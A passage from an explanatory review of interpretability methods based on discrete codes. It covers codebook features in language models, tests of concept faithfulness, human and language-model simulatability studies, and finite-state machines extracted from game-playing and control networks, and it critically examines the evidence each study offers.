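| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Film | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

Replacing all eight codes with copies of one has a dramatic effect, but the network never enters that state by itself because its selection rule always picks eight different codes. Eight copies of one code make a vector that is unusually long in one direction. Replacing only one code gives a more natural state, and its effect ranges from large to doubtful. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 generated texts per condition. If so, the result for songs is a rise from 8 texts to 13, which could easily be chance.

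The word search was also lenient. It counted any text containing "game" as being about video games, and any text containing "league" or "player" as being about football. The clearest successes therefore support only the claim that some codes push the model towards a family of words. They don't establish that a code has the same role in every context.

### Which network the codes explain

All of these findings concern finetuned networks, and the codebooks worked much less well when the network's weights were frozen. In the state-machine task, 96.39% of transitions were valid with attention codebooks when the whole network was trained, but only 58.48% were valid when just the codebooks were trained. Training the codebooks only to reconstruct the hidden states gave 43.44%. The one-layer story model also lost accuracy when its weights were frozen, though less than the 24-layer model described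 earlier.

The results on frozen weights may be poor because the original networks don't store their information in a form that so few codes can capture. The codebooks may also have been badly fitted, since Tamkin and colleagues did not tune each variant exhaustively. Either way, the clean codes are partly a product of the finetuning, and the original state-machine network may have tracked its states in some other form.

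People could deploy the finetuned network instead of the original. The codes would then be the values that pass from one component to the next, and the network in use would be the one researchers had studied. Tamkin and colleagues come close to proposing this when they suggest that slower generation may be acceptable in exchange for interpretability or control. In their measurements, the 410-million-parameter model ran at about half its normal speed with a fast search algorithm for codes, and at less than a third without one.

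This is a good reply for someone choosing which model to build, if they can accept the loss in speed and performance. It doesn't help someone who needs to know why an existing model behaved as it did. Even in the deployed network, a researcher's claim that a code stands for football is a separate hypothesis that still needs testing.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a more recent design that builds the codebook into a model's reasoning. The codebook is trained on images of written-out reasoning. Each code corresponds to a token in the vocabulary, and a decoder turns sequences of codes back into text. The decoder also receives unquantized features early in training, but the method later discards them, so the text has to come from the codes alone. The decoded text makes the codes easier to inspect than a list of numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer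 depends on the codes in the way the text suggests. Testing that would require interventions like the state-machine swaps.

### Codes fitted from outside

When researchers fit codebooks to a frozen language model, the network they are explaining stays the same. This approach also takes less compute to apply to larger models, because the model never has to run on the codes. However, there is no guarantee that the network uses the codes at all.

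Some of this work doesn't require the codes to have a meaning. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used codes to find circuits, the sets of components that carry out particular tasks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads in the language model GPT-2 Small and kept only the index of the most active latent, which gave each head one integer code per example. Half the examples required the task and half were corrupted versions with no correct answer.

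They then scored each head by the share of its codes that appeared only when the task was present. If a head uses codes 4, 9 and 17 on the proper examples and codes 9 and 30 on the corrupted ones, two of its four codes (4 and 17) are unique to the task, so its score is 0.5. Heads that score above a chosen threshold go into the predicted circuit.

On three tasks where earlier researchers had already identified the circuits, this method separated the heads in those circuits from the others better than three existing methods, with one exception. It needed only ten training examples and usually took less than 15 seconds. However, a head could use different codes because it responds to the corruption, even if it doesn't contribute to the answer. So for a new task, the method only identifies candidate heads to test by intervention.

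Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, instead used codes to measure how much information different parts of a computation share. They compressed whole blocks of hidden states into single codes with a VQ-VAE, then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. The mutual information between codes A and B is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

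where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if the codes are independent. If each code has two equally likely values and one always determines the other, it is one bit.

They compared these values within each task and found that hidden states held information about tokens beyond the next one when the task demanded it. The states also kept information about correct continuations that the model did not produce. Because the encoder computes each code from hidden states, two codes can't share more information than the states they summarise, apart from sampling error. A high value is therefore evidence that the states share information, but a low value may only mean that the compression lost some of it. The method gives averages over a dataset, so it can't explain a single answer. It also can't establish that the model used the shared information, since that would require changing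 the states and observing the output.

### Concept removal and its problems

Other researchers do treat fitted codes as concepts. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a system, CLVQ-VAE, to predict a model's activations in a higher layer from codes for a lower one. They applied it to two small text classifiers, RoBERTa and BERT, and to the language models Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA-2-7B, the latter about 17 times the size of the largest model that Tamkin and colleagues retrained. The decoder receives the encoder's unquantized output as well as the codes, so an accurate prediction doesn't mean that the codes contain all the information needed for it.

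Their faithfulness test removes a code's direction from the vector that represents a sentence. They find the token that contributed most to the model's prediction, look up its code v, and replace the sentence vector h with

h′ = h − (h·v / v·v) v

A probe, a simple classifier trained on the sentence vectors, then predicts the label. The more its accuracy falls, the more faithful the concept is considered to be. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell from about 88% to 6%.

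Film sentiment has only two labels, so a probe with no information would be right about half the time. At 6% accuracy, reversing every answer would give 94%, so the removal did not erase the sentiment information. For example, suppose a probe calls a sentence positive when its first coordinate is larger than its second. Subtracting the code (2, 0) from a positive sentence at (2, 1) gives (0, 1), and subtracting the code (0, 2) from a negative one at (1, 2) gives (1, 0). Both sentences have crossed the probe's boundary, so it gets both wrong, but the vectors still separate the labels perfectly. The test also measures the probe's answers, not the language model's.

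If we take the test at face value, CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in accuracy in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, more than any other method. But the results vary a lot. On news articles with BERT, it reduced accuracy by 13.0%, while a sparse autoencoder reduced it by 64.4%. On the same articles with LLaMA, CLVQ-VAE reduced accuracy by only 1.6%.

Garg and colleagues also asked 14 people to guess the model's verdict on 19 film reviews. Participants saw only a word cloud of the tokens that shared a code with the most important token, not the reviews themselves. They guessed correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 54.1% for word clouds from a clustering method, which is hardly better than chance. Language models acting as judges ranked CLVQ-VAE's concepts first in 66.7% of comparisons. The human result is encouraging, but the study used only 19 reviews, and participants could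 guess a verdict from a cloud full of hostile adjectives without learning how the model reached it.

An overlapping team developed VQLC, a simpler version for a single layer. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two clustering methods. LACOAT repeatedly merges similar token vectors and has to compare every pair, so it needed about 300 GB of memory for 200,000 tokens and exceeded 512 GB before reaching 300,000. VQLC needed about 50 GB for 300,000. The other method, K-means, groups vectors around a fixed number of centres and is also computationally efficient.

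They repeated the removal test on 12 combinations of model and dataset and asked three language models to rank the concepts by their relevance to each prediction. Ordering the methods by how many combinations each did best in gives almost opposite results for the two tests.

| Method | Largest drop in accuracy | Best average rank from the judges |
|---|---|---|
| LACOAT | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| K-means | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
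| VQLC | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Yu and colleagues suspect the removal test is at fault. K-means tends to put its centres where vectors are densest, and removing the direction of such a centre may disturb a sentence's vector even if that direction doesn't correspond to any meaningful concept. For an article about Olympic swimming, K-means produced mostly punctuation and function words, while VQLC produced "freestyle", "Michael" and "Thorpe".

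They may be right, but the judges' rankings can't settle the matter. The judges knew the sentence, the correct label and the model's prediction, and ranked the concepts by how relevant they looked. They would presumably prefer swimming words to commas even if the network had relied on information stored at the commas.

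## What it takes for a person to read a representation

The judges in the swimming example only rated how relevant a list of words looked. To read a representation, a person also has to say what its parts stand for and use them to predict or explain behaviour. For this, the representation has to meet five conditions, and one that meets four of them can still be unreadable.

### Five demands

Suppose a network decides when to open a greenhouse window, and someone has described it exactly with three on-off units: hot, raining and windy. The window opens when it is hot and neither raining nor windy, a rule anyone can read. Each row of the table changes this example so that it fails exactly one of the five demands.

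| Demand | A version that fails only this demand |
|---|---|
| Each unit stands for one thing | The "raining" unit also turns on whenever the door is open |
| It does so consistently | The "hot" unit turns on at 25°C on some days and at 32°C on others, with no visible pattern |
| The reader has a concept for it | One unit turns on above a certain vapour pressure deficit, a measure of how dry the air is that growers know and most people don't |
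| There are few enough units | There are 400 units, one for the heat at each plant, and the window opens when more than half are on |
| The reader can follow how they combine | Six familiar units decide the outcome, but no rule for combining them is shorter than a list of all 64 combinations |

These failures need different remedies. Retraining might split the rain-and-door unit in two, but it wouldn't help a visitor who has never heard of vapour pressure deficit and needs a grower to explain it.

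A reader's concept can also overlap with what a unit represents without matching it. *ConceptViz* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring sparse autoencoder latents, describes a user looking for a latent that represents superheroes. One promising latent fired for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not for traditional heroes such as Hercules. "Superhero" is therefore the wrong label for this latent, even though the latent may be consistent.

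A representation can have many units and still be readable if the reader has to consider only a few at once. A codebook of 10,000 codes is manageable if each input uses only one, because the reader can look that one up. With eight codes per attention head, Tamkin and colleagues' 24-layer model would use 192 codes for each token even if every layer had only one head.

### Simulatability and the feeling of understanding

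A representation is simulatable if a person can use it to work out what the network will output. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, divide a test of this into three phases. The participant first learns what the task is and may see a general explanation of the network. They then study examples along with the network's outputs, and finally predict its outputs on new examples. If f(x) is the network's output and Ψ(x) is the participant's prediction, the score is

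Simulatability = Prob{Ψ(x) = f(x)}

This measures output fidelity with a person in place of the extracted description, so a low score can come from errors in the description or from the person's mistakes in following it. If the description matches the network 90% of the time, a person who follows it perfectly will also score 90%. A person who makes mistakes in following a perfect description could get the same score.

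A participant can also get a high score without using the representation. If the network is usually right, anyone who is good at the task will match most of its answers. Researchers can guard against this by choosing test inputs on which the network is wrong half the time, so that a participant who always answers correctly scores only 50%.

People's sense of having understood is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Each chart had a highlighted region that supposedly determined the AI's decision. This region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 without it.

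Participants predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with full overlap, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did well above chance. In exploratory analyses, participants' ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so people with a misleading explanation may be unable to tell how well they have understood.

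Some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one the AI had used. So simulatability, the ability to predict a model's decisions, is only part of readability. For example, a person can learn that code 17 always leads to "yes" without knowing what code 17 stands for.

According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), most studies that ask people about explanations don't check those explanations against the network, and some may measure only a placebo effect. Better writing doesn't replace this check, since *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting explanations more fluently did not necessarily help a language model use them to predict another model's answers.

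### Interactive reconstruction

People can also show that they understand a representation by controlling it. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, showed participants a target image beside one generated from the current values of a model's latent dimensions. Each dimension had a slider, or a set of buttons if its values were discrete. Participants adjusted these until the two images matched closely enough, and could skip a target after 30 or 45 seconds. Someone who knows that one slider changes size and another changes rotation can match the target with little trial and error.

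The researchers tested the method on models whose readability they thought they knew. They used two artificial datasets, one of simple shapes and one of curves made by adding a straight line to a wave. A "ground-truth" model had one dimension for each property used to generate the data, such as size or slope. An ordinary autoencoder mixed these properties, and a variational autoencoder, which constrains its latent values during training, partly separated them.

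They compared the method with a single-dimension task, in which participants saw one output and guessed whether a given dimension was low, medium or high. In the version shown below, they could look at example outputs for each level. Each combination of task and dataset had 15 online participants, who worked with all three models.

| Dataset and model | Targets reconstructed | Single-dimension guesses correct |
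|---|---|---|
| Shapes, autoencoder | 15% | 61% |
| Shapes, ground truth | 75% | 75% |
| Curves, autoencoder | 34% | 81% |
| Curves, ground truth | 83% | 65% |

Reconstruction clearly separated the two models on both datasets, with the variational autoencoder between them at 51% and 63%. On curves, the single-dimension task made the autoencoder look more readable than the ground truth.

Interviews with three participants suggest why. In the single-dimension task, they matched the output to similar examples without working out what the dimension did. The autoencoder's "low" examples of curves were often very alike, and so were its "high" ones, which made matching easy. Some ground-truth dimensions were simple ideas but hard to judge from examples. For instance, a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that has barely rotated. Reconstruction is harder by matching because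 participants have to use all the dimensions together and see the effect of every move.

A person can reconstruct a target without understanding the model. Some participants moved the sliders one by one and watched whether the match improved. One said this took so little effort that they could hold a conversation at the same time. The completion rate is therefore an imperfect measure of understanding, though participants who understood the dimensions were usually more efficient.

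The researchers then used the task on models of handwritten digits, where nobody knows the true dimensions. Participants reconstructed 38% of targets with an ordinary autoencoder and 73% with a model that had a separate discrete unit for the digit, trained using labels. In a smaller study, participants asked to name this unit wrote "number", "digit" or "class".

Another model, InfoGAN, also had a discrete unit but learned it without labels. Participants using InfoGAN reconstructed only 51% of targets. The models differ in other ways, and several participants never noticed that they could use the buttons. But the result suggests that a discrete unit helps mainly when it matches a category that people already have.

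These figures may understate the gap between good and bad models, because the analysis kept only people who had reconstructed at least one digit. With ten continuous dimensions instead of five, 88% of participants remained for the model with the labelled digit unit, but only 42% for the autoencoder. The extra dimensions barely changed the first model's completion rate (73% to 71%), but in the smaller study, participants' ratings of how well they understood its dimensions fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5.

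On the artificial datasets, completion rates followed the models' disentanglement scores, which measure how closely each dimension tracks a single true property. These scores may not be an adequate substitute for testing people, however. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) examined maps of the pixels that affect each latent unit and found that the maps' interpretability seemed unrelated to disentanglement. The two findings are compatible if a unit can be easy to understand with a slider but hard to understand from a map.

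### Letting people choose how coarse the codes are

A finite codebook can let readers choose how much detail they see. Peng and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes, then gradually increased a penalty on the entropy of its distribution over codes. As the penalty grew, the network used fewer codes. At first it used more than one code for some classes, such as two for different kinds of handbag. Later, a single code covered T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses.

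The right level of detail depends on the task. The researchers reused the network to sort clothes into categories such as tops and shoes. With one labelled example per category, an intermediate level of detail worked best, with an accuracy of about 70%. With 50 examples per category, the most detailed version was close to the best, so the choice of level mattered much less.

They then asked 80 people which of four saved versions of a network would suit this three-way task. One group saw prototypes, the pictures that a decoder produces from the codes, and 55% chose the best version. Another group saw a graph of reconstruction error, and only 10% chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Many in this second group picked the version with the lowest error, which was too detailed for the task.

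With 20 people in each group, this is 11 people in one group compared with 2 in the other. The prototypes of a second kind of model did not help people beat chance. On two other questions, the most detailed version was the right answer, and people did well whatever they saw. So the evidence for prototypes comes from one question about one kind of model.

The participants also judged only whether a set of pictures suited a purpose, and never had to predict what the network would do with a particular image. A suitable level of detail doesn't guarantee suitable categories. The coarse code described above groups dresses with tops, while the task counted dresses as "other".

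### How many concepts people can use

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations that add up weighted concepts. One example uses 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2) and coffee table (−1.5), to explain why a network labelled an image "bedroom". In a study, 125 online participants guessed which of four classes the network had chosen for an image. Three groups first marked which concepts were present, from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and a fourth saw only example images from each class.

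| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image recognised | Accuracy at predicting the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

When explanations contained more concepts, people recognised the concepts more slowly and less accurately, but the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed. The researchers recommend using at most 32 concepts, although accuracy did not collapse at 32 and they tested no larger number in the prediction task. They based this limit mainly on participants' preferences. When participants chose among explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

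The interface also added up the weights for each class as participants marked the concepts, and the accuracy figures for concepts come from those totals. The study therefore measured how well people recognise concepts, and gives little evidence about whether they could combine 32 of them in their heads. It used only images where the explanation agreed with the network, so errors in the explanation did not affect the results.

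Researchers still use these numbers as a standard. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls eight concepts or fewer the range "previously identified as optimal for human accuracy". That claim is too strong, because accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between 8 and 32 concepts, while individual accuracies had a standard deviation of more than 20 points.

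Ross and colleagues suspect that a representation with 100 dimensions may be inherently unreadable because of limits on working memory, unless the reader needs only a few dimensions at a time. Their experiments used at most ten continuous dimensions, so this remains a plausible guess.

### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask language models to judge latent units or to predict a network's outputs. How well the models agree with people depends on the question. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a model judged whether changing a latent had produced a particular effect on generated text. The model agreed with a human annotator 92% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (93%). In *From Input to Output* (2026), an automated system scored interpretations of 40 sparse autoencoder latents. Its pass-or-fail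 verdicts matched one researcher's judgements of plausibility on 38 latents and another's on 37.

Agreement was much worse in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where a language model and three psychologists decided which of 723 candidate latents were valid. The psychologists accepted 138 and the model accepted 286, with 103 in common. The model found 75% of the psychologists' choices, which the paper presents as evidence that the model is a useful assistant. But the psychologists rejected 64% of the model's choices, so it could not have replaced them.

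*ACORN* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about ratings of written explanations. Language models' ratings correlated moderately to highly with people's, but adding a model to a panel of three or more people made no difference or made the results worse. Some researchers compare language models only with each other, although two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, gives a correlation of 0.74 between two models' ratings of how coherent latents were.

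There is little evidence that language models behave like people when predicting outputs. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though agreement varied between models. In *ConSim*, three language models ranked explanation methods similarly, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank them the same way. A language model can also take in hundreds of concepts in one prompt, so its success with a long explanation is weak evidence that a person could use that explanation.

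A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found that the language models often didn't need the explanations to predict the network's outputs. On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the class names matched the network more than 70% of the time. The network was wrong on half of the test cases, so the language model must have reproduced at least 40% of the network's errors without any information about the network. Adding explanations usually made little difference, though it helped more on a difficult task with easily confused emotions.

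Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops a model from answering this way, but it creates another shortcut. Explanations that only put the hidden name next to the label, for example "surgeon" next to "Class_0", scored higher than every real method in the test, though they contained nothing about how the network made its decisions.

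## State machines extracted from game-playing networks

Koul and colleagues used a method they call quantized bottleneck insertion to extract a state machine from a network that plays the Atari game Pong perfectly. The machine has only three states, few enough for anyone to remember. But when two of the same researchers later studied such machines in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021), their team reported that it was very difficult to work out what the states were for.

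### From a network to a state machine

The Atari network receives one image frame at a time. Its first layers turn the frame into a list of features, and a recurrent layer combines these with its memory, a hidden state of 32 numbers, to choose an action. The method makes both the features and the hidden state discrete:

1. Run the trained network and record its features and hidden state at every step. For Atari, the researchers let the network play normally for a random number of steps and then added random actions, so that the recordings covered more situations.
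2. Train two autoencoders, one to rebuild the features and one to rebuild the hidden states. Each has a ternary bottleneck, whose units round to −1, 0 or +1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the network, so that it runs on the rebuilt features and hidden states.
4. If the score drops, finetune the network to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run the new network and record every transition: the old state, the observation, the new state and the action.
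6. Give each distinct bottleneck pattern a number, and enter the transitions in a table with a row for each state and a column for each observation. This table is the Moore machine.
7. Minimize the machine by merging states and observations that it doesn't need to keep apart.

The rounding in step 2 needs a special activation function. The usual choice, tanh, is steep around zero, so units rarely settle there. Koul and colleagues use

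φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

which has a slope of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 at x = 0. Small inputs therefore stay close to 0, and the network can learn to use the middle level.

The Atari bottlenecks for the hidden state had 64 or 128 units, more than the 32 numbers they encoded, so the compression comes entirely from rounding. Sixty-four ternary units allow about 3 × 10^30 patterns. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that extraction by discretization scales exponentially with the size of the hidden state, which restricts it to small networks. Koul and colleagues' machines stay manageable because they include only the patterns that came up in play, 373 of them in one version of Pong. The table therefore has no entries for anything that did not occur in play.

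On artificial tasks with known solutions, the method usually recovered the correct minimal machine, but the result could depend heavily on the size of the bottleneck. For one grammar with a four-state solution, a 16-unit bottleneck gave exactly four states, while an 8-unit bottleneck gave 115 and made mistakes on 4% of strings. A large machine can therefore result from poor quantization rather than a complicated network.

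Minimization reduced one Pong machine from 373 states and 372 observations to 3 states and 10 observations, and the machine still earned the maximum score of 21. Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, needed only one state because the network always moved the chicken up.

In other games, the networks' scores fell before minimization began. The original Breakout network scored 773. After the researchers inserted the bottlenecks, it scored between 25 and 85, and finetuning raised this only to between 377 and 423. They traced the remaining loss to the quantized network never pressing the fire button, which the game requires after the player clears the first board. This situation is rare, so an autoencoder can have a low average error and still fail to preserve it, even though nearly half the score depends on it. The Breakout machines also describe the finetuned network, which plays noticeably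 differently from the original.

### Why the smallest machine was hard to read

A Moore machine gives each state one action, so a policy that uses three actions needs at least three states. The minimal Pong machine has exactly one state per action, so a reader who knows the state knows what the network is doing, but not why. The choice between actions depends entirely on the ten observation symbols, each of which stands for a large set of frames. Koul and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attempt a full analysis of what the observations and states meant.

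Danesh and colleagues looked at the frames that lead into a single state of a minimal machine. In Pong and Bowling, they could see no relation between these frames. In Ms Pac-Man, the frames for one state came both from the start of the game, when the board was full of rewards, and from near the end, when few were left. Some showed a ghost close to the player, and others showed no threat. The algorithm had merged these situations because it preserves logical equivalence, keeping two states apart only when this is necessary to reproduce the recorded actions.

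Gaps in the transition table make merging even easier. A table with 373 states and 372 observations has 138,756 cells, and the researchers can fill only those that come up in play. The minimization algorithm, which Paull and Unger published in 1959, treats an empty cell as compatible with any entry. Suppose states 12 and 90 both move the paddle up, but state 12 has received only observation 5 and state 90 only observation 61. The algorithm can merge them if this causes no conflict elsewhere, even if the ball is approaching in one state and moving away in the other.

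Each of the ten Pong symbols leads to a single state, whatever the current state is, so the ten would merge into three, one for each destination, if the table had no gaps. They probably remain separate because some combinations of state and symbol never occurred.

Danesh and colleagues report results for two bottleneck sizes per game, which show how minimization changes a machine's structure. A decision point is a state from which the next state depends on the observation.

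| Game and bottleneck units (memory, observation) | States | Decision points | Score | States after minimization | Decision points after minimization | Score after minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (32, 50) | 383 | 0 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Pong (64, 100) | 384 | 2 | 21 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Breakout (32, 50) | 2,479 | 4 | 404 | 8 | 8 | 404 |
| Breakout (64, 100) | 1,659 | 5 | 404 | 11 | 11 | 404 |
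| Lunar Lander (32, 32) | 1,426 | 195 | 180.4 | 41 | 41 | 165 |
| Lunar Lander (32, 64) | 1,389 | 249 | 204.9 | 19 | 19 | 147 |

The first Breakout machine shrank from 2,479 states to 8, but its decision points, the states where the observation matters, doubled from 4 to 8. A reader of the large machine could study those 4 states and ignore the rest, whereas the observation matters in every state of the small one.

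The Lunar Lander machines also lost 15.4 and 57.9 points, or 9% and 28% of their scores, even though the procedure is supposed to preserve behaviour. The gaps are a likely cause, since landings vary and will produce combinations that nobody recorded. The scores have no error margins, so the smaller loss may be partly chance, but the larger one is hard to attribute to chance.

### Keeping the large machine

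Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the machine before minimization and simplify only the way they draw it. If state 4 always leads to state 5 and state 5 to state 6, they replace the run with one dotted arrow that gives its length. They also unroll loops that the machine passes through only once per visit, and combine parallel arrows between the same two states. A person marks where the game's start-up and closing phases begin and end, and each phase is also drawn as a single arrow. None of this changes the machine's behaviour, and what remains is mostly decision points, of which a Bowling machine with 630 states had only five.

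To find out what separates two branches, they compare an observation that leads down one with an observation that leads down the other. Their tool, differential attention, gives every pixel a value, and the values add up to

Σ S_i = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

where o₁ and o₂ are the two observations and f is one of the bottleneck's units before rounding. A pixel with a large value contributed a lot to the difference. The tool repeats this for each unit whose rounded value differs and averages the maps.

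In Pong, the reductions left one decision point, at the start of each round, with three possible loops. (The table lists two decision points for the larger machine, but one may belong to the start-up phase.) The map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The two frames were almost identical, but a closer look showed that the ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds. The network was responding to this difference, which seemed to have no strategic value. From the map alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the network was watching the ball to plan its shot.

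The approach worked best on two small control tasks. In one, CartPole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The simplified machine has two decision points, one for pushing left and one for pushing right. It pushes left until the pole's velocity becomes positive, then pushes right. The switch back to the left depends on both the velocity and the angle. This is easy to follow partly because the inputs are already named quantities, whereas a Pong network receives only pixels, so someone has to supply the concepts.

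### Functional pruning

After their work on Pong, the researchers suspected that many decision points were accidents of training. They tested this with functional pruning, which removes the least-used branch from each decision point in turn. Whenever the machine would have taken that branch, it takes the most common one instead. If the average score over several runs stays within a set tolerance, the removal is made permanent.

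This deliberately gives up logical equivalence. Danesh and colleagues compare an unnecessary branch to a driver choosing between two equally good routes to a shop by whether the temperature is odd or even. The temperature determines the route, but the driver could ignore it and arrive just as quickly.

The experiments covered seven Atari games with two bottleneck sizes each. Pruning removed every branch that depended on an observation from all 14 machines without lowering any of their scores, and one Ms Pac-Man machine gained 20 points. Each pruned machine plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen. When the experiment was repeated on networks trained with a different algorithm, R2D2, pruning again removed every decision point. The machines therefore didn't need to respond to the screen to earn their scores, even if their responses looked strategic on a map of important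 pixels.

The implications for the original networks are less clear because the games were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same frames. Even if a network tracked the ball and could cope with someone moving it, its recorded states would still form one long chain, and anyone could get a full score by replaying its actions without seeing the screen. Pruning can't distinguish this network from one that has memorised a sequence. To do that, a researcher would have to change what happens on the screen and see whether the network adapts.

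The two readings of Pong illustrate the problem. Koul and colleagues concluded from the minimal machine that the policy reacts to the current frame and needs no memory. Danesh and colleagues concluded from the pruned machine that it ignores observations and follows a memorised sequence. The teams trained separate networks, but their minimal machines were about the same size, so the same network could be read either way. In a game that always unfolds the same way, the time determines the frame and can largely be inferred from it, so a machine can rely on either.

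Danesh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that a network won't necessarily learn a blind solution just because one exists, and that their networks did learn to branch on observations, though not usefully. This is a fair defence of the Pong finding, where they identified what the branch depended on, but it doesn't establish that the networks would ignore a ball in an unexpected place.

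The researchers had less success where the environment varied. In Lunar Lander, pruning reduced the number of decision points only from 195 to 184 and from 249 to 230, and lowered the score by about 8 points each time. They found that the distance to the ground usually mattered most, but could not summarise the machine as a whole. When the Atari games included randomness, different episodes had few states in common. The method may not be good enough for these games, or the networks may store many separate sequences and match each new frame to the nearest one. Apart from the Atari games, the study covered only three control tasks, and the researchers judged the machines' readability themselves.

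### Small controllers that nobody has to read

Researchers have extracted state machines from recurrent networks since the early 1990s. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes the classic method, which clusters similar hidden states and treats each cluster as one state of the machine. The paper's own version keeps the most common transition for each input symbol and splits a state when its transitions conflict. The paper also cites Casey's 1996 proof that if a recurrent network robustly learns a language that a state machine can recognise, it must organise its hidden states to match that machine. The proof doesn't cover a network that has only learned to score well.

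Much recent work extracts state machines to verify them. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on planning problems in which the player sees only part of the situation. They extracted finite controllers from these networks because a program can calculate a controller's expected score exactly, which isn't possible for the networks themselves. They criticise Koul and colleagues' bottleneck because its number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of units, it can't represent random changes of state, and its straight-through gradients are biased. Their replacement lets the user set the number of states in advance. During training it uses soft mixtures of the states, which it gradually hardens.

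Three states were enough to keep nearly all of the original performance on most of the seven single-environment problems. In one pursuit problem, the network reached its goal with a probability of 0.85 and the three-state controller with 0.84. The number of states measures how much this controller remembers, but it is a poor guide to how long the controller would take to read. The controller chooses its action from both its state and the current observation, and the problem has about 158,000 observations, so a complete description has up to about 474,000 entries.

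The extraction also treats the network as a black box, learning only from pairs of observations and actions, so the three states need not match anything in the network's hidden state. On harder problems, where one controller must handle many environments, the gap between network and controller sometimes grew as the network improved. Removing the finite-memory restriction from one controller closed the gap, so the small memory was the cause. A machine that stays small while the network improves may be leaving out what the network has learned.

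In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) prove that their extracted machines are correct. They trained small recurrent controllers to imitate hand-written programs that move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Controllers trained on addition examples with at most three digits added 5,000-digit numbers without error in tests. In one version, every column of the controller's matrices is a probability distribution over next states or actions, and choosing the most likely entry in each column gives a discrete machine.

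The researchers proved that the extracted machines follow the hand-written programs exactly on inputs of any length. The proof for the neural controllers themselves needs further assumptions, which the researchers checked only by experiment. It also helped that they wrote the target programs, because they knew the steps of addition before they extracted anything, whereas nobody has a correct Breakout program to compare a machine with.

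### State machines in transformers

A transformer carries no hidden state from one step to the next, so it isn't obvious where to look for a machine's states. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the activations just before the output. The method builds a machine from the transformer's labels for chosen strings. It then compares this machine with a rough partition of the activations, searches for a string on which the machine is wrong, and revises the machine until the search finds none.

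They trained one-layer transformers on seven simple languages and extracted the correct machine from most of them. Parity was an exception. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of strings of 100 symbols they were right only 46% of the time. Yet in two of three runs, the method returned the perfect two-state parity machine in under a quarter of a second. The transformers were right on short strings, and the search evidently stopped before it reached the long ones. The two-state machine is small and easy to understand, but it describes parity better than it describes the transformers. Across the three runs, the extracted machines matched the transformers only 50% of the time near the end of the long strings.

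Extraction can also reveal that a network has learned the wrong thing. When the researchers trained transformers only on valid strings, some never learned to reject invalid ones. For the language of strings containing only 1s, the transformers scored 0% near the end of the test strings, while the extracted machines matched the transformers 100% of the time. Each extracted machine was the correct machine without its rejecting state, and in a case this simple, a reader could see the error immediately.

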